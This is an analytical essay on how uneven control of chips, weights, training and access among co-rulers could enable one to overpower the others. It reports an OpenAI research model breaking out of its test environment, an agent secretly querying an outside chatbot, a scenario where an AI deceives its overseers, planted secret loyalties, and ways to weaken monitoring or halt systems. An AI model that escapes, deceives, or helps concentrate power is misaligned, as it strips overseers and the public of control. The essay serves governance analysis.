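# Unequal control of AI and compute among co-rulers, and the power shifts it can cause

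## Ruling groups, relative power and promises nobody can enforce

When a few people rule a country together, each depends on the others to keep the bargain that divides wealth and office among them. Advanced AI could upset that bargain if it takes over work that rulers now need soldiers, officials and workers to do, and if one ruler controls more of it than the others. Suppose three rulers split the state's revenue equally. One commands the army, another runs the police and the civil service, and the third runs the main computing cluster, the chips on which engineers train and operate the state's AI systems. At first, the cluster seems the least important of the three posts. Then, over a single year, its AI systems become good enough to fly the army's drones, search the police files and do most of the ministries' paperwork. The rulers still split the revenue equally, but what each could take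 or hold in a fight has changed a great deal.

These three are co-rulers: they jointly hold supreme power, and no authority above them can enforce their agreements. The spoils are the wealth, offices, territory and say over policy that they divide among themselves. Their relative power is what each could secure by force if bargaining broke down. No ruling group of this kind exists today, so the evidence has to come from formal theory, past dictatorships, rivalry between states and the inner workings of AI companies. That evidence only partly applies.

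A modern AI model is a very large neural network that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by programmers, as explained in an appendix to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A long computation called a training run produces the model's weights, a file of learned numbers. Training a model and running it afterwards both require compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Unlike chips, weights can be copied quickly. *AI 2027* imagines spies moving a file of about 2.5 terabytes out of a data centre in under two hours.

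### No court above the rulers

Co-rulers have no court to enforce their agreements, as business partners do. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), names two features that shape all politics inside dictatorships: no independent authority can enforce agreements among the leading figures, and violence is the ultimate arbiter of their conflicts. A better-drafted constitution would not solve this problem. Boix and Svolik (2009) point out that an authority strong enough to guarantee the division of the spoils would itself be a check on the rulers, and rulers who submitted to it would no longer hold supreme power. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, add that in the extreme case, actors in a dictatorship can make no binding commitments at all.

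Each ruler therefore keeps their share mostly through their ability to fight. If a co-ruler could expect to win a third of the spoils by force, after allowing for the risk of defeat and the damage from fighting, they have no reason to accept much less, and the others have no reason to offer much more. The shares can still vary somewhat, because fighting destroys some of the spoils and all three rulers can gain by agreeing on a division instead.

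Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate how such a balance can hold with a model that Acemoglu and co-authors published in 2008. Any subgroup of rulers that has more power than the rest can eliminate them and divide the spoils, but nobody can enforce a promise among the survivors to stop there. Suppose three rulers have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The two weaker ones could combine to remove the strongest, but the ruler with 3 will refuse because the ruler with 4 would then remove him. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three stay in office. If AI then raises the strongest ruler's power from 5 to 8, he outweighs the other two combined and can remove both.

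That last step goes beyond the original example, in which power stays fixed, the stronger side always wins and a purge has no downside for the winners. The model is therefore better at explaining why a balance holds than at predicting what the rulers would do if they saw it was about to shift. It also doesn't guarantee that the strongest member survives. In a four-person version with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker members form a stable group and eliminate the strongest.

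### Dividing spoils and dividing power

Co-rulers can split revenue equally and still hold very unequal power. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) count a deal as power sharing only if it both hands out spoils and shifts power, so that the ruler would suffer consequences for breaking it. Ruling deals commonly include spoils, such as a cabinet minister's large salary, car, house and government contracts to pass on to relatives. They call a deal that only hands out spoils a "pure spoils transfer". Their example is the bargain in several oil-rich states of the Arabian Peninsula, where citizens give up political organisation in return for well-paid public jobs. Those jobs give them no power over the ruler. A rebel group that keeps its weapons after a peace settlement does have such power, as does a faction whose members hold senior posts in the security services, so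 the same benefits would be harder for the ruler to take back from them.

The equal thirds in the opening case began as power sharing in this sense, because the ruler with the army and the ruler with the police could each hurt a partner who cheated. As AI takes over what soldiers and policemen did, the same thirds drift towards a pure spoils transfer from the ruler with the cluster to the other two. Nobody has to rewrite the agreement for this to happen. The two still draw their income and gradually lose the means of defending it. A co-ruler who merely acquired a larger palace would be richer than the others without threatening them. (The line is not perfectly sharp, since money has always bought soldiers too.)

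The other two could demand enough AI of their own to defend themselves, but Meng and colleagues caution that the means of defending a share of power are usually also the means of attack. A rival with troops can punish a ruler who breaks his word, or can stage a coup. For that reason, they regard the net effect of sharing power on a leader's survival as ambiguous. Formal institutions, such as a council with real control over the agenda, offer a gentler way to enforce promises. But where institutions are weak, nobody can enforce a promise to obey the council either. Meng and colleagues deal with one ruler facing a challenger, whereas in a group of near-equals every member is in both positions at once.

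### A promise the rising ruler cannot make

Suppose the other two rulers are nervous, so the ruler with the cluster offers to guarantee the equal thirds permanently. Even if the offer is sincere, the other two know that next year this ruler will have the motive and the means to take more. A bargain that fails for this reason has a commitment problem. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, traces such problems to the lack of an effective monopoly on force, whether among states or among factions within a weakly institutionalised state.

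In his basic model, two sides can agree on how to divide today's wealth but cannot commit to later divisions. The declining side can fight now, while its chances are fairly good, or accept a payment today and enter the next round weaker. The rising side would prefer to pay for peace, because peace avoids the losses from fighting and the rising side would keep most of what is saved. It can hand over wealth today, but it can credibly promise only as much future wealth as the declining side could still take by force then. If the shift in power is large enough relative to what peace saves, even all of today's wealth is too little to compensate the declining side, so it fights.

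In this account, neither side lies or miscalculates. Both can see that fighting destroys part of the spoils and that some peaceful division would leave each of them better off. But part of that division has to happen later, when one side has grown stronger and will set the terms.

This problem comes from a power shift, a change in relative power between one round of bargaining and the next, and not from steady inequality. If the cluster had always made one ruler stronger by the same margin, the other two would have settled long ago for smaller shares, and they would have no reason to prefer a fight this year to a fight next year. A ruling group may therefore stay at peace when one member has a large but steady lead, yet break up when a member's lead is small but growing fast.

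### Rulers and the people who could refuse

Until now, every ruler has depended on other people for some of his power. Svolik writes that most dictators do not personally control enough resources to govern alone. When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in July 2000, he inherited a coalition of old comrades-in-arms, business elites and Baath Party officials that his father had assembled to support the succession. Rulers also need people to carry out their orders, and those people may refuse. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. After protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force against the population. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and he was executed after a summary military trial.

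*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, starts from rulers' dependence on other people. Armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, which spreads power through society even under a dictator. AI systems that obey one person could replace all of these people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the supporters dictators have needed to administer the state and prevent uprisings. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the AI they use internally, says that a traditional coup requires many human conspirators, while one run with highly advanced AI could need only a small group.

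These works mainly concern the public and its government, but their argument also applies to people who already rule. Soldiers who can refuse to fire on a crowd can also refuse to arrest a co-ruler, and that possibility has protected co-rulers from one another. Co-rulers also had reason to reward the partner who brought in the army's support, because they needed the army. A co-ruler with loyal automated forces needs neither the soldiers' consent nor the partner who used to secure it. Forethought comes close to this point when it warns that a coup leader could later replace even the closest allies with AI.

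How soon this could matter depends as much on which systems rulers install as on what AI can do. In April 2025 Forethought judged that the danger required AI far more capable than what existed then, and that loyal AI would become a threat once armies and governments had deployed it. It also expected strong pressure to make such systems follow the law, so loyalty to one person would not come by default. Kastner (2025) observes in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* that a person who seizes power with obedient AI looks basically identical from the outside to a person whose AI is using him and will later turn on him. A co-ruler who replaces officers because he doubts their loyalty may therefore have similar doubts about the AI.

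### Where the question comes from

The theoretical half of the question is decades old. Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations. From the mid-1990s, and especially after a 1995 article by James Fearon, political scientists tried to explain formally why two sides would fight when fighting harms both sides and they could agree on a division without it. The first answers focused on information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve, and has reason to exaggerate them. Powell's work between 1999 and 2006 helped to move attention to commitment. One reason he gave was that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more. After a few years the fighters usually know each other's strength quite well, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why they keep fighting. Powell calls this shift a research bet and grants that no theorem rules out the older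 explanation.

Powell also identifies a weakness in his account. His mechanism seems to require a very large shift in power, and rivals who see one coming can often offset it by spending more on arms. He writes that in places with weak institutions, it is much less clear what would produce a shift that is both large and rapid. A compute cluster whose AI improves sharply within months might produce one, but Powell does not discuss AI, and it would still have to be shown that better AI leads to greater force. Most of the models he surveys also have only two actors, which limits their use for studying a group of three or more.

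The writing on AI-enabled coups dates from 2025 and mostly treats a seizure of power from outside or above. Forethought considers a small group or a single person taking over a state, in some versions through exclusive access to AI capabilities. *AI Behind Closed Doors* focuses on elected governments. Kastner's scenario follows the head of a leading AI company who plants secret loyalties in its models, so that they serve him while appearing to serve everyone. Members of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, put the chance that a CEO uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI does not take over, and higher if small cabals are included. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), is about rivalry between three companies within a month of one another in AI development.

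The worry that one partner might end up with everything predates these scenarios. Kastner quotes an email in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued against a company structure that would let the email's recipient become a dictator if he chose. The email became public through the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

This literature covers power struggles within a ruling group only briefly. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an Oversight Committee that includes the President and several of his allies controls the superhuman AIs. An appendix mentions that the committee might keep its power permanently, possibly after purging some of its members, and places the core of that struggle in 2028, but the story never shows it. In Kastner's version, a few committee members consider grabbing more power, but the AI, already loyal to the CEO, scares them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Under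 the AI Futures Project post, one commenter listed a power struggle within a small group like the committee among the scenarios still worth exploring, and another asked how additional people in a cabal would change the way power consolidates.

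## What a co-ruler can control: chips, clusters, training runs, weights and running systems

Control of the cluster in the opening case consists of separate powers that different people can hold. These include buying the chips, keeping the electricity on, guarding the building, deciding whose jobs run, setting the aims of the next training run, keeping the file of weights, granting permission to use the finished model, and switching it off. Each is a control point, a place where someone can start, direct, copy, withhold or stop AI capability. Three rulers could each own a third of the chips while one of them held nearly all the other control points.

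Actions by AI companies and the US government in 2026 provided real examples of rationed access and forced halts. The case for the other control points is based mostly on how the technology works, since no ruling group has yet fought over them.

### Chips, electricity and the building

A ruler who controls the chip supply can decide whose compute grows, but this power works slowly. Installed chips keep running for years, so an embargo hurts a rival only by preventing growth. If all three rulers start the year with equal compute and plan to double it, but one receives no new chips, that ruler ends the year with half as much as each of the others. The co-rulers would probably see the gap coming, because large deliveries and new power lines are hard to hide. A supplier who quietly sends the better chips to one site would be harder to catch. The supplier can resume deliveries at any time, but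 can recover delivered chips only by sending someone to fetch them.

Cutting the electricity to a data centre takes effect within seconds. OpenAI traced one outage of its services to a power failure in a data centre belonging to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers. OpenAI kept copies of its databases around the world, but it could not switch a whole region over to them without manual help from the provider, and its services recovered fully only after the provider had restored the region. OpenAI then planned to put a layer under its own control between its applications and the provider's databases. The outage was an accident and the provider was trying to help, so a ruler who runs models in a partner's building should expect less help in a quarrel. However, a ruler who cuts the power also shuts down anything of their own that is running there.

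The building is the part of an AI system that ordinary force can take. The ruler with the army could openly surround the cluster in an afternoon and then deny the other two access to it. Using the cluster would be harder, because the soldiers would need engineers with working credentials and the keys to any encrypted weights. The previous operator might also have wiped the machines or sent a copy of the weights elsewhere. The ruler who seized the cluster could therefore stop it almost at once but could use it only weeks later, if at all. The army also becomes less of a threat as automation proceeds. If the cluster's own AI flies the drones that guard it, the army may no longer be able to take it.

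### Computing time and the aims of a training run

Whoever operates a running cluster decides how much of it each job gets, and can change the shares in minutes, much more easily than moving chips. Suppose three rulers share 90,000 chips equally and one of them operates the cluster. He shifts a tenth of each partner's share to his own projects, so he now has 36,000 chips and they have 27,000 each. The partners see their jobs slow by about a tenth, which they could mistake for the effect of maintenance. Unless they can read the records of which jobs ran and for whom, they can see only that the cluster is busy. When they find out, they can demand their old shares back, but the operator keeps whatever he built with the extra compute. Forethought expects senior figures in AI projects to have this kind of influence and to be able to steer compute towards their own projects.

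Whoever manages the recovery from an emergency can gain the same power. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model broke out of its isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with a path to the internet. It then decided job by job which could safely resume, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. A month later many jobs were still waiting. OpenAI had good reasons for that order, but in a ruling group, whoever set the order would choose whose research advanced while everyone else's waited. Oversight also uses some of the same chips. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the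 monitored models use to run, so an operator could cut monitoring to gain compute and reduce scrutiny.

Control over the aims and data of a training run determines what a model is good at and whose orders it follows. Forethought imagines military robots whose developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. The gap would be wider among co-rulers, because an instruction to obey the ruling council doesn't specify what a drone should do when the council splits two to one, or when one member declares an emergency and orders the arrest of the others. Whoever writes the training examples decides what the drone does in these cases, possibly before the other rulers realise that a decision is needed.

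Controlling a training run is a slow way to gain an advantage, because a large run takes weeks or months, but every copy of the finished model carries the result. Partners with access to the data, the training code and the logs can check what the run rewarded. Partners who receive only the weights can only test the model, and their tests might miss a secret loyalty. To undo the training, they would have to retrain the model or go back to an older version, and they would need someone else's cooperation if they hold neither the cluster nor the old weights.

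### Who keeps the weights

Whoever holds a model's weights can run it on their own chips, alter it and remove its safeguards without asking anyone. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from the owner's inventory. Nobody can reliably take a copy back, because nobody can prove that the returned copy was the only one.

A secret copy of the weights has limited value. It doesn't improve after the theft, while the people who hold the training cluster keep improving their version. A co-ruler with a copy but no chips is protected against losing access to the weights, but the copy would be of little help in an immediate conflict. A co-ruler who also has a modest cluster could run the same AI systems in smaller numbers, which may be enough for planning or hacking but far too few to administer a country.

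A ruler who keeps the model weights and lets partners use the model over a network can later cut them off, but a ruler who gives partners copies of the weights can't take that access back. Forethought recommends that AI projects secure models that lack guardrails even against their own senior executives. Among co-rulers, this would prevent the ruler in charge of the cluster from copying the weights on their own, so that ruler would have strong reason to resist it.

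### Permission to use a model

In the clearest recent case of rationing, the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to launch partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defence, and Anthropic would pay for up to $100 million of usage. Many partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement.

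Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic was then admitting about 150 more organisations to the project, based in more than 15 countries, once they met its security requirements. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic meant the programme to help defenders. Inside a ruling group, the same arrangement would put a member who was left off the list at a disadvantage. For some weeks, another ruler could search the police's and the army's software for security flaws unknown to either force. If Anthropic's forecast is right, rivals with their own developers would catch up within about a year. A co-ruler with no developers would depend on someone else for access for longer.

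A few days after that expansion, the US government withdrew permission from the company itself. On 9 June Anthropic had released one underlying model in two versions: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was available to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June the company received an order barring all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both versions, including its own foreign employees. The order gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order, and Fortune (2026) identified its legal basis as national security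 export controls.

Anthropic objected publicly but complied that night. It had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round some of the safeguards. In its own tests, Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

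The government gained more than the pause. Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models, staff to work alongside them and significant compute for testing and research, partly building on existing cooperation. A co-ruler who can withhold permission could likewise trade it for a role at other control points. OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the government as still undecided about its role in regulating and evaluating models before release.

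Withdrawing permission is fast and easy to reverse, and the people who lose it know at once. Two features of Fable 5 suggest how a ruler could use the same power less visibly. When Fable's filters block a request, a weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. A ruler who ran the service for the other two could remove that notice, and they might go on believing that they had the best model. Anthropic also requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. Co-rulers who planned their moves with a partner's AI would give that partner a similar record.

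### Stopping a running system

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a central system called Control Room that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system covers every research job in which a model is producing output, including jobs that generate training material. If the system goes down, the output stops too. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, explains that the stop works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on researchers building a stop function into their programs.

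The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the job, and that decision can take much longer. On 20 September a research agent at OpenAI found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity behind a highest-priority alert if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Three rulers who had to agree before a job could be stopped might easily take longer than OpenAI's staff.

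Because output stops when Control Room goes down, anyone who can break it can halt the research models, including a ruler who has soldiers but no passwords. If the models instead kept running when it went down, an operator could escape a halt by sabotaging it. Under either design, a halt affects only the machines connected to the stop system. Copies of the weights on other clusters keep running, and the halt delays the ruler it targets without taking the model away.

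The powers that stop AI tend to be obvious when someone uses them. Several of those that build one ruler's advantage are much quieter.

| Control point | What the holder can do | How fast | Would the other rulers notice? | Can anyone copy it or take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Decide whose compute grows | Months to years | Probably, if shipments are large | No copying; recovering delivered chips takes force or consent |
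| Electricity | Shut down a whole site | Seconds | At once | Reversible after a restart |
| Possession of the cluster | Deny it to others, and perhaps use it later | Hours to deny, weeks to use | At once | No copying; others can retake it by force |
| Computing time | Favour one ruler's projects | Minutes | Only with access to job records | Shares are reversible; the work already done is not |
| Aims and data of training | Decide what a model does well and whom it obeys | Weeks to months | Hard to tell from the weights alone | Every copy carries the result; undoing it takes retraining or an older version |
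| Custody of weights | Run, alter or copy the model | Hours to copy | Possibly not | Easy to copy, nearly impossible to recall |
| Permission to use | Grant, ration, downgrade or withdraw access | Hours or less | Withdrawal yes, a downgrade perhaps not | Reversible while the holder keeps the only weights |
| Halting | Stop a model's output | Seconds after a decision | Users notice at once | Reversible; does not reach copies elsewhere |

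### Authority on paper and control in practice

AI companies have written down who may decide such things. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists conditions for halting development and oversight mechanisms among their shared features. This formal authority can be strong or nearly worthless, depending on who would act on it.

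On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this. Over the weekend it replaced its first interim chief executive with a second. On Monday Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, announced that it would hire Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. By the night of 21 November the company had agreed to take Altman back under a mostly new board that included only one of the four directors who had removed him.

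The board had formal authority over every control point inside the company, but it could not run any of them without the staff, and it had no other source of chips. Altman, who held no office for those few days, had the engineers' support and an offer from a company with a great deal of compute. Some of the circumstances were specific to this case. The employees were free to resign and faced no threat of force, and many expected to profit from a share sale that the dismissal had put at risk. Engineers working for a dictatorship might be unable to resign, or might face violence if they tried.

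The June 2026 directive, by contrast, got Anthropic's models switched off within hours. The Commerce Department did not operate the models, but one letter was enough because the company would have faced legal enforcement if it had refused. OpenAI's board had no threat against employees that outweighed what Altman and Microsoft offered them. Co-rulers are closer to the board's position. If two of them vote to remove the third from the cluster, no court will enforce the vote, and much depends on whether the engineers still give the third access.

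### Two routes to exclusive access inside a project

Those 700 signatures mattered because OpenAI could not build models without the people who had signed. Forethought expects automation to weaken that kind of dependence. When it wrote in April 2025, many AI researchers needed powerful models for their daily work, which kept access fairly wide. Once AI can do the research, a project's leaders can replace the researchers, and perhaps only the leaders will still have access to the best systems. They could then develop further models alone. This would give them exclusive access, meaning the use of AI capabilities that the other co-rulers do not have. If one ruler runs the cluster, the others lose a source of information each time an engineer leaves, as well as someone who could refuse an order. The other rulers could insist on keeping their own people inside, but this would slow the research,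 which may be hard to defend if the group also fears a foreign rival.

Safety rules can also lead to exclusive access. As models become better at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, Forethought expects projects to restrict who may use them. The restrictions would cover even the projects' own employees, who could use versions with few guardrails when Forethought wrote. A chief executive could then ask to be exempt from the restrictions and from monitoring, arguing that this would save time or reduce legal liability. A head of state could cite national security. Each request might sound reasonable. In a ruling group, the member in charge of the cluster could propose strict limits on a dangerous model, get the other two to agree, and end up as its only regular user.

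Project Glasswing bears out part of this forecast. Anthropic developed a capability it thought too dangerous for general release, and chose who got it. But access widened quickly. The programme grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and a week later the public got a model of the same class with safeguards. In October, according to Anthropic, security professionals could apply for any of three tiers of access with looser filters. Forethought's worry, however, is about insiders. Anthropic was rationing access among outsiders, many of whom were customers it wanted to keep, while a ruler has much less commercial reason to admit rivals.

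Project leaders might also hide how capable their models are. Forethought noted in 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. Outsiders have since gained some view of such models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, a dispute procedure and conversations with employees. Co-rulers could demand similar access for their own inspectors, and would do best to ask while the project still has enough employees for the inspectors to interview.

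## How a lead in AI becomes a lead in power

Suppose the ruler with the cluster ends up with 1.5 times as much compute as a partner. This threatens the partner only if the extra compute produces better AI and the better AI produces force that works against someone with armed guards, and either step could fail.

A compute gap of that size could open within a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If two rulers started with equal compute, their combined stock of chips also grew 2.5 times in a year, and one of them received two-thirds of the new chips, he would end the year with 1.5 times the other's compute.

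### A simple model of the research feedback loop

Researchers use AI to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. The resulting AI then helps with the next round of research. A one-line model with assumed numbers illustrates why the strength of this research feedback loop matters so much.

Let A stand for a ruler's AI capability and C for compute. Capability grows at the rate

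dA/dt = C^a × A^f

The exponent a sets how much extra compute speeds up research. With a = 0.5, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so 1.5 times the chips makes research about 1.22 times as fast. The exponent f sets how much existing AI speeds up the search for better AI. It is the net effect of better AI adding research labour and the remaining improvements getting harder to find. Two rulers start with equal capability, and one always has 1.5 times the other's compute.

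| Value of f | The leader's capability divided by the laggard's |
|---|---|
| 0 | Approaches 1.22 |
| 0.5 | Approaches 1.5 |
| 0.75 | Approaches 2.25 |
| 0.9 | Approaches 7.6 |
| 1 | Grows without limit |
| Above 1 | The leader takes off first; the laggard needs about 1.22 times as long |

When f is below 1, solving the equation shows that A^(1−f) eventually grows linearly, and 1.22 times as fast for the leader. The long-run ratio is therefore 1.22^(1/(1−f)), which is about 1.5 at f = 0.5.

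At f = 1, both rulers' capabilities grow exponentially, and the leader's growth rate is 22% higher. If the laggard's capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.17 times as capable after one year and 2.2 times after five. This divergence is slow, but if the laggard's capability doubles every month, the leader reaches the same ratios twelve times as fast.

With f above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. In reality some resource would run out first, so the date only marks when the curve becomes very steep. If f = 2 and the leader's curve reaches infinity at month 12, the laggard's does so at about month 14.7. At month 6 the leader is only 1.18 times as capable, a gap the laggard might reasonably ignore. At month 11 the ratio is 3, and two weeks later it is above 5.

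Capability has no natural unit, so these ratios need interpretation. If A is the amount of expert work that a ruler's AI can do in a day, a ratio of 1.5 is like having 50% more staff, which is useful but rarely decides a fight. The strength of the loop matters more than the size of the compute gap. A ruler with three times the compute ends with a ratio of only 1.73 if f = 0, while a ruler with 1.5 times the compute ends with 7.6 if f = 0.9.

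### Is the loop already speeding up?

In this model, capability grows at a steady percentage rate if compute grows steadily and f is below 1. If capability growth speeds up while compute growth does not, f may be above 1, or may be rising as AI takes over more of the research. A one-off discovery could also speed up capability growth temporarily.

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

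The estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Readers also cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, so a co-ruler who sees only what the cluster's controller releases could miss it.

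nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a discussion thread that has run for more than two years, offers a different reading. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company may simply have had one speed-up from the same technique, at different times. On that reading, the data show how a laggard catches up by adopting the leader's method, and they are much weaker evidence of a feedback loop.

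OpenAI's own figures are more dramatic. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed this loss for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looking at 13 models on a fixed sample from OpenAI's codebase. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

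In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that a simpler explanation should be considered first. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused compute. If gw is right, the seven-fold figure reflects this backlog and will not last.

Loss also tracks capability poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic likewise notes, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training,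 in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Broader capability indexes show no matching break in trend. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), describes METR's hypothesis that perplexity and capability measures diverge because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. If AI did that 26% instantly and changed nothing else, all the work would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because AI-led work still takes time and supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace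 of AI development inside frontier labs* pairs this measure with two others, on how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute. Co-rulers would want the same three measures for the cluster.

Benchmarks may exaggerate what AI contributes to real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. A leader and his frightened partners could therefore badly overestimate his lead if they judged the cluster by its test scores.

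AI very probably now speeds up AI research at the leading companies. But none of this evidence can show whether f is slightly below or slightly above 1, which in the model determines whether a modest compute lead stays bounded.

### Compute bottlenecks

The main argument for a lower f is that research needs experiments, which need chips. Even a million AI researchers with good ideas would have to wait for computing time to test them.

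*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. After reading METR's assessment, Davidson judged the first stage much stronger than he had thought and the third a bit stronger. He changed his mind least about the second stage, where compute could be the constraint. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps but doesn't test the more moderate view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson doesn't estimate the strength of the whole loop, and he thinks it is still uncertain whether progress would keep accelerating.

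Some improvements to training methods also show their full value only in very large runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson gives the made-up example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. AI researchers confined to a fixed cluster would never reach the larger benefit. He agrees that this weakens the loop, but probably only slightly, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress.

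A bottleneck may not help the weaker ruler. It lowers f, which makes a runaway lead less likely, but it can also raise a, because chips then matter more. With a = 1 and f = 0, a ruler with 1.5 times the other's compute ends up 1.5 times as capable, instead of 1.22 times. The gap stays limited but closely follows the division of chips.

### Copying and catching up

The results so far apply to two rulers who do their research in isolation. In practice, a laggard can learn from the leader, which changes the results a great deal.

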